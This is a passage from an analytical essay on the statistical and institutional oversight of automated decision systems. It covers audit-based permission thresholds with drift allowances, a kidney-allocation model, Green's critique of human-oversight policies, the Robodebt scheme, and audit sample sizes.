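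In the April audit at the invented benefits agency, the upper confidence limit for wrong rejections was 13%, above the risk limit of 10%. The committee sensibly raised the rejection threshold to 0.95, but it had no separate evidence that rejections above 0.95 met the risk limit. Under an evidence rule, automatic rejection would have stopped until a sample from some narrower range of scores passed. In the meantime, caseworkers would have received about 2,500 files a quarter on top of their usual 5,000.

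People still make the main value judgement, which is how many errors to tolerate, but they make it once, in advance, rather than each quarter with an anxious director asking whether an error rate of 13% is close enough to the 10% limit. The operator also gains a reason to pay for audits, since better evidence can let it automate more decisions.

### How a range of scores earns permission

Deng's fraud framework, published in August 2026, turns this idea into a procedure. A manager begins by fixing the scoring model, up to 40 possible cut-offs for approving payments and up to 40 for blocking them, and a risk limit for each action. In the main test, no more than 2% of approved payments could be fraudulent and no more than 5% of blocked payments could be legitimate. The procedure then repeats these steps every day:

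1. It picks payments for audit at random, giving each the same known chance, such as 10%.
2. It adds an audited payment to the evidence only after the true outcome has arrived.
3. For each possible cut-off, it counts the audits and errors in a recent window of time and works out how old the evidence is on average. The manager must choose the window before seeing any errors.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate, adds an allowance for drift, and compares the total with the risk limit.
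5. It uses the highest approval cut-off and the lowest blocking cut-off that pass. If none passes for an action, it switches that action off.
6. If the two ranges overlap, it keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic blocking, because trimming the blocking range would create a new range that nobody had tested.
7. It sends everything else to people, and counts the audits of automated payments as part of the same staff workload.

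Step 5 is not specific to fraud. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) also uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and abstains when none has.

The test in step 4 is:

upper confidence limit + (drift rate × mean age of the evidence) ≤ risk limit

The drift rate is the assumed maximum daily rise in the true error rate. A longer window includes more audits, which lowers the first term, but it also makes the evidence older, which raises the second.

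To get the upper confidence limit, Deng measures how badly a possible true error rate p explains the observed rate q:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the average true rate was p or more, the chance that n audits would show an error rate of q or less is at most e^(−n × kl(q, p)). The limit is the value of p at which this bound falls to an agreed number, which has to be very small because a procedure that searches dozens of cut-offs every day will eventually find one that passes by luck. Deng therefore divides a total 5% chance of error among all the cut-offs, both actions and every future day. On the first day, each of 40 approval cut-offs gets about 0.038%, or 1 in 2,600.

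### Why past audits need an assumption about change

The formula needs a drift term because past audits alone can't guarantee today's error rate. To prove this, Deng imagines two worlds with identical records up to this morning. In one, every payment the system approves today is legitimate, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. Because the records are identical, the procedure approves the same payments in both worlds, so no upper limit on the error rate below 100% can hold in both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) had already proved a similar result about estimating a model's accuracy on new data.

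Watching incoming cases for signs of change catches some kinds of drift, but it can miss drift in which the cases look the same and the right answers have changed, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, simulated a small change of this type in software that sorts customer requests, and monitoring caught it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that when the mix of correct answers changed, every detector that relied on the inputs or on the model's confidence missed it, though a simple test on the model's decisions caught it 95–99% of the time. A committee should therefore chart the share of cases that the system approves and rejects, which takes almost no effort, but it can't treat a flat chart as proof that the error rate is steady.

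Deng has to assume a limit on change instead, namely that today's error rate is at most the average rate in the audited period plus the drift rate times the mean age of the evidence. Suppose today's rate is above the 2% limit and drift could account for at most half a percentage point. Then the average rate in the audited period must have been above 1.5%, and the formula gives the small chance that a sample from that period would have had few enough errors to pass. Over all cut-offs, actions and days, these chances add up to at most 5%. So if the assumption about drift is right, there is at least a 95% chance that the procedure never automates a range whose true error rate is over the limit.

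The guarantee is only as reliable as the drift rate it assumes. In Deng's simulation, where the true error rate had drifted slightly above the limit, a procedure that assumed no drift wrongly gave permission up to 99.96% of the time. The worst figure was about 61% with half the correct allowance for drift, and about 4% with the full allowance. An allowance 50% larger than the correct one nearly eliminated wrong permissions, but it also cut the average chance of authorising a safe range from 29.5% to 1.2%.

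The operator's own history may not be enough to determine the drift rate. When Deng used earlier audits to put an upper bound on past drift, the bound was typically between about eight and 16 times the entire risk limit, because the audits were too sparse to rule out very large swings. A committee would have to choose the rate partly by judgement. This is the weakest point in the case for the approach, because it moves the argument about whether to stop the system into a technical setting that few outsiders will notice.

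### A day when approval passed and blocking failed

The formula shows how narrowly automatic approval passed in Deng's online-payments record, the one with 85 errors in 6,643 audits. The candidate range was every payment with a fraud score of 0.0373 or below, and the evidence for it was on average 15.21 days old. With an upper confidence limit of 1.906% and a drift rate of zero, the sum was:

1.906% + (0 × 15.21) = 1.906%

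An ordinary 95% limit for the same sample would be about 1.5%, so checking many cut-offs and dates at once cost about 0.4 points.

Only 0.094 points remained below the 2% risk limit to allow for drift. Over 15.21 days, that allows a rise of about 0.006 points a day, or less than 0.2 points a month. A manager who thought fraud among low-scoring payments could rise faster would have had to give up this range, although a narrower one might still have passed.

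The failure of automatic blocking that day was typical. Only one of the three historical datasets Deng used, a set of bitcoin transactions, ever produced enough evidence for automatic blocking. High scores are rare in fraud data, so a random audit includes few of them. This bias would be useful for the benefits agency, because automatic rejections are usually the decisions that hurt applicants most, and an evidence rule would tend to leave them with caseworkers unless the agency paid for more audits.

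### The cost in staff time

Audits produce the evidence for automation, but they use up staff time that automation is meant to save. Deng measured both effects in the online payments, assuming outcomes took three days to arrive.

| Payments audited | Payments needing human review, including audits |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% produced too little evidence to support a wide approval range, so more payments went to analysts as undecided cases. Raising the rate above 10% mainly added work and did little to expand what the system was allowed to decide. The best rate depends on the data. For the bitcoin transactions and a third dataset, of card payments, it was 20% even when outcomes arrived immediately.

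Less can be automated when outcomes arrive late. With 20% of bitcoin transactions audited, automation fell from 75.3% when outcomes were immediate to 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late. Lenders can face much longer delays. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of loan defaults, which a lender may observe only 6 or 12 months after making the loan. The benefits agency has a shorter wait, because a reviewer can decide a file again within days.

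The review load can also rise far above its average. For card payments, people had to review 46% of cases on average, but all of them in at least one hour in twenty. An agency with staff for 20,000 deferrals a year could not absorb many weeks in which every case needed review. This would count as the evidence rule working as designed, but applicants waiting for a decision might object to the delay.

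It is also unclear how much the elaborate procedure gains over a simple one. Cut-offs that Deng fixed once, from early audits, automated 81.9% of online payments, against 84.4% for the full procedure with no allowance for drift. The observed error rate exceeded the limit 3.9% of the time with the fixed cut-offs and 6.2% of the time with the full procedure. On the bitcoin data, both exceeded it about a fifth of the time. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the true underlying rate, because small daily batches will sometimes exceed the limit by chance. But a committee that promised the public "no more than 2%" would have to explain why some batches exceeded it.

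### What happened as the drift allowance rose

Deng repeated the tests with increasingly large allowances. The table gives the average share of cases that remained automated. The allowance is a percentage of the risk limit for each period, so a 1% allowance on a 2% limit is 0.02 percentage points. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments, one time step in the bitcoin data and a month for account openings.

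| Drift allowance per period | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online payments | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Account openings | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

For online payments, allowing for a rise in the error rate of 0.05 points a day ended nearly all automation. An operator that wants to keep its system running will quickly notice this and will have a strong incentive to argue that its cases hardly change.

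The account openings were a separate stress test on synthetic data. Before examining the individual records, Deng wrote down that the test would pass only if an allowance of 10% returned every case to people in all ten runs. All ten runs failed, with about 99% of cases still automated. The arithmetic was sound. Because the evidence was only about a month old, a monthly allowance of 10% used up only about a tenth of the risk limit, and the evidence could have absorbed a monthly allowance of between 71% and 91%. Deng concludes that no single percentage can serve as a warning level for every system, so a committee can't borrow its drift rate from another organisation.

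The test was probably so easy to pass at zero drift simply because fraud was rare. Of the 324,334 applications in the test months, 4,289 (1.3%) were fraudulent, so the system could have approved every application and stayed under its 2% limit. A risk limit of this kind controls the share of approvals that are wrong, but does not require the system to catch any fraud. If few applicants are ineligible to begin with, the committee needs a stricter limit or a second measure.

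### A threshold that corrects itself

One candidate for that second measure is the share of all the system's errors that nobody reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that controls this share without needing a drift rate. People review every case in which the system's confidence is below a threshold, and they spot-check a random few of the rest. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, and people review more cases from then on. The threshold falls slightly when they find an error among the low-confidence cases, where review was already going to catch it.

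Suppose the target is to let at most 10% of errors escape, and people spot-check 5% of confident cases. One error found in a spot check then moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found among low-confidence cases, because the spot check finds only about one in 20 of the errors among confident cases. The movements cancel out when people catch 170 low-confidence errors for every 20 errors among the confident cases. The spot check misses 19 of those 20, so 19 of the 190 errors escape, which is 10%.

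Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of escaped errors approaches the target as errors accumulate, however the cases change. This is consistent with Deng's impossibility proof, which concerns the error rate today, because Gibbs and colleagues guarantee only a long-run average. Extra caution later can offset a month with many escaped errors, but it doesn't help the families wrongly rejected in that month. The method also assumes that auditors are always right, and in its basic form it limits a proportion, so if the system starts making twice as many errors, twice as many can escape. These limitations may be acceptable for a steady stream of low-stakes cases. For benefit rejections, it is better to ask what the error rate is today, as in Deng's framework, even though nobody can answer that without an assumption.

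### Kidneys, and a threshold with a margin of uncertainty

The October 2026 kidney study by Pollack and colleagues applies a similar principle to the choice between offering a kidney in waiting-list order and trying to place it faster outside that order. The system checks the estimated chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers against a threshold.

The threshold is 1/(1 + β), where β is the harm of needlessly taking a kidney out of sequence divided by the harm of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in it. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds. The system acts only if the whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. For one group of kidneys in good condition, the interval ran from 91.8% to 93.9%, so the system kept them in sequence. For another group, with more scarring, the interval ran from 48.6% to 71.0%, which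 includes two-thirds. No other rule covered those kidneys, so the system deferred them.

The system resolved 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, but the evidence was stronger for some than for others. The system uses two models, a decision tree and a short list of rules taken from a larger model. Both models were confident and agreed on 79.4% of the kidneys, and they matched the historical outcome in 84.9% of those cases. For another 14.2%, only one model was confident, and the system used that model's answer. These answers matched the outcome only 57% of the time when they came from the tree and 61% when they came from the rule list. A committee would probably want to require both models to agree, at least at first, although this would raise deferrals from 6.5% to 20.6%.

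The study also leaves out drift. Pollack and colleagues divided the kidneys into training and test groups at random, so both groups came from the same years, 2016–2019 and 2023–2025. The share of kidneys accepted within 100 offers fell from 71.8% in the earlier years to 57.8% in the later ones. The models take the year into account, but the confidence intervals don't allow for further change. For one rule that keeps kidneys in sequence, the interval starts at 68.2%, and a fall of less than two points would undermine the case for the rule. Including Deng's drift term would have shown that the rule was fragile.

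A confidence interval also cannot establish whether the action is allowed. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national transplant network (OPTN), warns that out-of-sequence placements generally break its allocation policies and that more organs have gone unused as such placements have increased. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys were placed this way in 2024, and that the typical point at which staff left the sequence had moved from offer 393 to offer 28. A model trained on recent practice could make staff more efficient at something the network is trying to limit. Even if a policy permitted these placements, compliance might be hard to check. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record an objection that one proposal for faster placement "would not be auditable" because the records of how long a kidney had been on ice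 were unreliable.

### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 cases

Because both models consist of readable rules, a reviewer can check the rules instead of each individual kidney. Pollack and colleagues had their AI agent find 10 to 20 relevant papers and check all 113 rules against them. The agent kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and flagged eight as questionable.

All eight rules would take kidneys out of sequence, and the agent suggested leaving them in. Six involve high creatinine, a sign that the donor's kidneys were not filtering blood well. Surgeons often declined such kidneys in the past, but the agent cited studies in which many worked well after transplant if the injury was recent. A statistical audit of past decisions would not catch this kind of mistake, because the rule correctly predicts what surgeons did, and what they did may have been wrong. Yet reversing the rule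 could backfire, because if surgeons go on declining these kidneys, keeping them in sequence will delay placement while the organs deteriorate. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing one of the rules, that the change would depend on clinicians acting on the new research.

The counts are weak evidence. The agent had instructions to give priority to creatinine rules, so it is unsurprising that most of the questioned rules concern creatinine. The instructions also encouraged permissive judgements and set no standard for rating the papers. The agent wrote a script that sorted most rules by type, and no physician has validated the results. More encouragingly, the literature check and the statistics pointed to some of the same weak spots. If staff had followed the agent's advice, they would have taken back 32% of the kidneys that only one model had been confident about, but only 10%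 of those on which both agreed.

Reading the benefits agency's rules could reveal that its system treats every gap in employment as a sign of fraud. It would not have helped the family whose file contained another household's income, because the error was in the data, not the rule, and someone had to open the file to find it. The method also requires rules that a person can read, and many scoring models, including the one Deng used, instead combine dozens of decision trees into a single score.

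### The choices left to a committee

Both studies are retrospective. Deng simulated the audits and the delays on public datasets, with no analysts involved, and Pollack and colleagues used a third model in place of the experts who would receive the deferred kidneys. So neither study shows how tired staff handle the cases returned to them, or whether an operator would switch off automation for a profitable range of decisions because of a calculated figure of 2.1%.

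Even a working evidence rule would leave a committee with a good deal to decide:

- **The risk limit, and what it counts.** In Deng's card data, fraud made up about three times as large a share of the money approved as of the payments approved. A limit on the number of errors can hide large losses.
- **The drift rate.** The committee has to set it before seeing the audit errors, and should publish its reasons.
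- **Whether each group needs its own evidence.** A system can pass overall and fail one group badly. But evidence for each of fifty groups takes far more audits, as Priye and colleagues calculate, and if a small group never gets enough, its members will always wait for a person while others get instant answers.
- **The audit rate and the number of staff**, including how many people the operator must keep available for the weeks when a range loses its permission.
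- **How much agreement to require** when a system uses several models, and which action takes priority when two ranges overlap.
- **What counts as a correct decision, and who says so.** Auditors can be wrong, and past practice can be too.
- **Whether the automated action is acceptable at all**, however accurate it is.

The committee should also ask how many cases the rule returns to people. As *SHIFT-JEV* points out, a system that abstains on every case never exceeds its risk limit. An agency could meet even a very strict limit by sending all 100,000 applications to staff who can handle only 20,000, and the audit figures would look perfect while the queue grew.

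## The case that oversight committees excuse systems that should not be used

Suppose a benefits agency's system passes every audit, but the law does not let the agency reject people on the kind of evidence the system uses. Every rejection is unlawful, including the ones that reviewers marked as correct. A committee that spends its meetings on error rates may never notice this. Its favorable reports will also reassure legislators who might otherwise have asked whether the agency should use the system at all.

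Sceptics expect oversight committees to excuse systems that should not be used, and to do so often. Once a committee exists, an operator can tell critics that experts are already dealing with the problem. Blame also becomes harder to assign, since the director can point to the committee's approval and the committee can point to the director's final say. A committee that can change thresholds will also tend to treat every objection as a request to change one. If a resident objects to the police scoring people at all, the committee may respond by raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7.

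Operators do cite their overseers, as the French education ministry and West Midlands Police have done. The operator of a bad system could do the same, though citing an overseer doesn't make either of those two systems bad.

### Green's study of 41 policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a similar argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up academic and news coverage, and collected documents about two controversial kinds of American tool: risk scores for criminal defendants and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance and ten concerned the American tools. Green identified the central principle of each document and found three principles in all.

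| Principle | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive for federal agencies | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No document defines "meaningful" |

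The counts come from a non-random sample and describe what policymakers wrote, not what agencies did. Green's argument depends much more on evidence about how people perform the role these policies give them.

People tend to defer to automated advice even when other information contradicts it, and training reduces this tendency without removing it. A study of live facial recognition in London found that police judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

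Green thinks the difficulty of the task is part of the problem. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the system's mistakes, which is harder than deciding the cases.

Some evidence counts against this case. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many erroneous scores, and people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. It is also not always clear that an override is a mistake. Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders, for example, may have been applying a value that the risk score left out. Green's evidence ends in 2021 and largely concerns people reading a score or a match, so it is a weaker guide to how well staff supervise newer AI systems that can produce arguments for their answers.

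### Does the criticism apply to committees?

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, and distinguishes it from collective arrangements such as New York City's public task force. The experiments therefore don't test standing committees. A committee can avoid some of the pressure to defer to the system by having its reviewers decide sampled cases before they see the system's answer. If they see the answer first, they may repeat the caseworkers' mistakes.

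Green's second criticism, that human oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate, applies more easily to committees. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion has not removed the concerns.

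Oversight can also shift blame from the people who supply or adopt a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them, although by the chief's own admission the department's software was wrong 96% of the time.

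Green goes further and argues that even effective human oversight would help legitimise unjust systems, by making it harder for critics to argue that they should not be used at all. This is persuasive when the objection has little to do with accuracy, as with mass surveillance. It is much less persuasive for a benefits system whose main fault is that it rejects too many eligible people, because oversight that greatly reduces those errors actually makes the system more acceptable.

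### Justifying a system before using it

Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing, and to have the justification approved by the public or a democratically accountable body before using the system. Green does not want governments to give up algorithms or to let them run unsupervised.

The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights that greater accuracy could not fix. It would then ask how much individual discretion the decision requires, and how strongly rigorous tests support trusting the algorithm with that task. A trustworthy algorithm could make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion. The agency would not use an untrustworthy algorithm for decisions that need a lot of discretion. In all other cases people would decide by default, and the agency could involve the algorithm only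 where research showed that it improved their decisions.

If the plan relied on staff to catch errors, the agency would have to test whether they could, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and plan how to monitor them after launch. Green suggests using existing approval procedures, such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

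Under this proposal, a standing committee could do the monitoring. The order matters because a committee that arrives after launch usually takes the system's existence for granted. Another weakness is that the agency writes the justification, and elected politicians who want the savings may approve it. Politicians who wanted savings strongly backed Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### How Robodebt created debts

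Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. According to *Robodebt*, a page on the website of the Australian Greens political party, the cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 and expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The online system started in September 2016, and versions of the scheme ran for four years. The scheme replaced manual checks of people's incomes with software that averaged annual income figures from the tax office.

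Averaging caused errors because a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a worker has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports no earnings, and receives unemployment benefit. The worker then finds a job, stops receiving the benefit, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the worker seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. The software then calculates an overpayment, although the worker owes nothing.

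An average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not by itself establish that a debt existed. The Federal Court eventually found the scheme unlawful. In its response to the later inquiry, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before then.

No threshold could have fixed this. If a committee had set the software to ignore apparent income gaps below A$10,000, there would have been fewer debts, but the invented worker would still have received one. Among people who reported honestly, those with the most uneven earnings had the largest apparent gaps, so a higher threshold would have left many of the worst errors in place. Deferring doubtful cases to staff would not have helped if the staff had used the same averages.

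An audit sample might have missed the problem too. Reviewers who checked the sums against the scheme's own method would have marked the worker's debt as correct. They would have found the fault only by checking the law and the worker's payslips.

The government could have used averages only to decide whom to investigate, and then calculated any debt from actual fortnightly earnings. But that would have changed what the software was allowed to do, not where its cut-off lay, and would have brought back much of the manual work the scheme had replaced.

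### The body that the Royal Commission wanted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm and did not conclude that oversight was useless. The quotation appears in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Removing a person matters if that person had the time and authority to ask for payslips, but someone told to confirm the income averages would have made little difference.

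The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, agencies would have to explain their automation in plain language and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. Letting experts examine the rules might have done the most against Robodebt, because a welfare lawyer could have seen from a single page of them what was wrong with averaging.

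The proposed body would examine a system's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list does not include lawfulness, although Robodebt's central fault was that it was unlawful. The government's reply, quoted in Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*, did say that oversight should ensure automation is "in accordance with legislative protections".

In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, proposed a panel to oversee automated decision-making. Nobody can know whether that panel would have stopped Robodebt. It might have if it had asked for the legal basis of averaging, but probably not if it had received only recovery figures.

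### What Australia had done by late 2026

The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023. But iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had committed only to "considering" the monitoring body.

Consultation on the legal framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, but they proposed no body to audit those decisions. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 July 2026.

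Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September to force the government to act. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) quotes her telling parliament that the government had implemented neither the framework nor the monitoring body. It also reports that the government had made no commitment to safeguards, which overlooks the July announcement. Still, three years after the inquiry, the government was promising to develop a framework it had already agreed to consider.

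Other measures cover parts of the problem. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that from 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Having a person review the output does not exempt them, which closes the loophole Green found in rules about "solely" automated decisions. The government is also planning an AI safety regulator, but the proposals described in EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) concern misbehaving AI systems and the companies responsible for them, not agencies' routine decisions about welfare.

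Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that set older people's aged care funding for most of a year, during which staff could not override wrong results. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". This account comes from a politician promoting a bill, though the head of Council on the Ageing, an advocacy group, also complained that there was no human oversight.

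Chaney's proposals for high-risk decisions include mandatory human oversight and the power to override, the kind of safeguard that Green distrusts. This would be better than leaving staff unable to correct a tool even when they see an obvious mistake. But Green's evidence suggests that the government should also test whether staff override the right cases, and ask why the tool needs so many corrections.

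*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October, more than two years after it began suspending them over computer errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. An independent body could have tested that claim before the penalties resumed.

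Even a good monitoring body might not address the causes of harm. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individual rights better and show some promise, still untested, against wider harms, but do little about the structural sources of the risk. The expected saving was one obvious pressure when Robodebt was launched, and no auditor of algorithms would have had the power to remove it from the budget.

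### What ended 24 other systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, from chatbots to benefits software. It builds a timeline for each from news stories, court documents and other public sources. Twenty-four had been abandoned, mostly because the organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to drop it.

Operators who chose to stop using a system often did so after outside pressure. Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about such tools, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias. Courts and regulators could force an unwilling operator to stop, but those cases took longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours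 and more than $40,000 in expert fees to secure a settlement.

Reviewers had mixed success in New Zealand and Chile, where the government made the final decision. A New Zealand minister halted a model for predicting harm to children after a request for ethics approval revealed major concerns. Chile's government rejected an outside audit that found a similar system was measuring poverty instead of children's safety.

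Johnson and colleagues also found some support for Green's proposal. Missouri published its plan for an algorithm to assess home care eligibility before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, and outside researchers found that it contained logical errors and would severely cut care for many people. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri when explaining that early notice has sometimes led operators to abandon an algorithm before it could do harm.

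The study can't show how often committees succeed. The researchers chose cases that were well documented publicly, and a committee that quietly persuades an operator to drop a project leaves little public record. For example, the West Midlands committee's part in ending a project to predict gun and knife crime is known mainly because researchers interviewed the people involved. Operators also rarely explained why they had abandoned an algorithm.

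A system is harder to remove when its operator depends on it. When courts ruled against benefits algorithms, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people, while a chatbot could be withdrawn within days. An operator that keeps trained staff and a manual procedure in reserve can follow a committee's recommendation to withdraw a system.

### Faults to correct and faults that call for withdrawal

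A committee can ask whether any change to the system's thresholds, data or model would make its decisions lawful and reasonable. If so, the committee can help correct the fault. Examples of such faults are the benefits agency's faulty wage data and mixed-up household records, and a model that drift has made less accurate. The operator may still need to switch the system off while engineers repair it.

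A system should be withdrawn if no changes to it could fix the problem. Robodebt's income averages could not prove the debts, however carefully anyone tuned the software. The same applies when no law permits the automated action, or when the law requires a person to exercise discretion and the software decides alone. It also applies when the system's purpose is unacceptable, although people will disagree about that more than about a missing legal power.

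Courts and legislatures have the final say on those questions, but a committee can raise them early. Before it looks at any error rate, it can require the operator to set out the system's legal basis in writing. It can have reviewers decide sampled cases from the statute and the original evidence instead of the operator's manual. If the answers are poor, it can publicly recommend withdrawing the system. The sceptics are right about a committee that may discuss only thresholds. Such a committee could have overseen Robodebt for four years and influenced which debts were sent, but it could not have objected that they were unlawful.

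After a system is withdrawn, its past decisions also need review. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, operators that abandoned an algorithm already in use did not reconsider its decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, while hundreds of others with similar losses received nothing. A committee that recommends withdrawal should therefore ask for a list of everyone the system turned away.

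## What random samples of decisions can and cannot show

The benefits agency would have to reopen all 10,000 of a year's rejections to find everyone its system had wrongly turned away. Its committee can read only a few hundred. Whether that is enough depends on what the committee wants to learn.

### How many files to read

Suppose reviewers reassess 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct approvals would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of files gives a good estimate of this limit. With 70,000 approvals a year, finding no errors in the sample is still compatible with about 700 wrong approvals.

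Measuring an error rate takes more files than showing that it is small. If the committee expects about 5% of rejections to be wrong, and wants an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457 files

Halving the margin of error to one percentage point would quadruple the sample to about 1,825 files. The total caseload hardly matters, since 457 files would give almost as precise an estimate for a million rejections as for 10,000.

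A random sample gives less precise error rates for small groups. A group that accounts for 5% of rejections supplies only about 23 of the 457 files. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would expect to find about one wrong rejection among them. Even if they found none, the upper confidence limit for the group would be 12%. The committee can draw extra files from the group, as long as it gives the group's files less weight when it calculates the overall rate. Because the group has only about 500 rejections a year, reading about 240 of them would achieve the two-point margin. Flagged cases don't belong in these calculations unless the committee knows each one's chance of being selected.

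Detecting a change takes the most files. Suppose the rate of wrong approvals doubles from 2% to 4% between two periods. For each period, the committee needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 files

Here 0.03 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real doubling at 80%. The April audit covered 400 approvals, and at 400 a quarter the chance of detection would be only about 38%. Pooling three quarters' files on each side would fix that, but the committee would then take most of a year to notice a change and would rely on the kind of old evidence for which Deng's fraud framework adds a drift allowance.

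### A separate sample for each outcome

If the committee drew 600 decisions at random from the whole caseload, it would get about 420 approvals, 120 deferrals and 60 rejections. With only 60 rejections, it could measure a 9% error rate among rejections only to within about seven percentage points. The April audit avoided such a small sample by drawing 200 rejections separately.

A combined error rate would also obscure an increase in wrong rejections, the errors that hurt applicants most. At April's rates, 2,100 approvals and 900 rejections would be wrong over a year, or 3.75% of the 80,000 automated decisions. If wrong rejections doubled, the agency would wrongly turn away another 900 applicants, but the combined rate would rise only to 4.9%.

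Deferrals need a different measure because caseworkers decide them instead of the system. The agency can compare the caseworkers' decisions with what the system would have done if forced to choose. A single match proves little, since a coin toss would match half the time, so the committee has to look at a whole range of scores. If approving everyone who scored between 0.05 and 0.08 would have been wrong only 4% of the time, and the sample was large enough to keep the upper confidence limit below 5%, deferring those cases was unnecessary.

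People whose cases the system defers also have to wait. The agency can calculate waiting times from its records without drawing a sample, but it has to include cases that are still open, or the longest waits will be missing. It should also report the wait that one applicant in ten exceeds, because the average can be short while some people wait for months.

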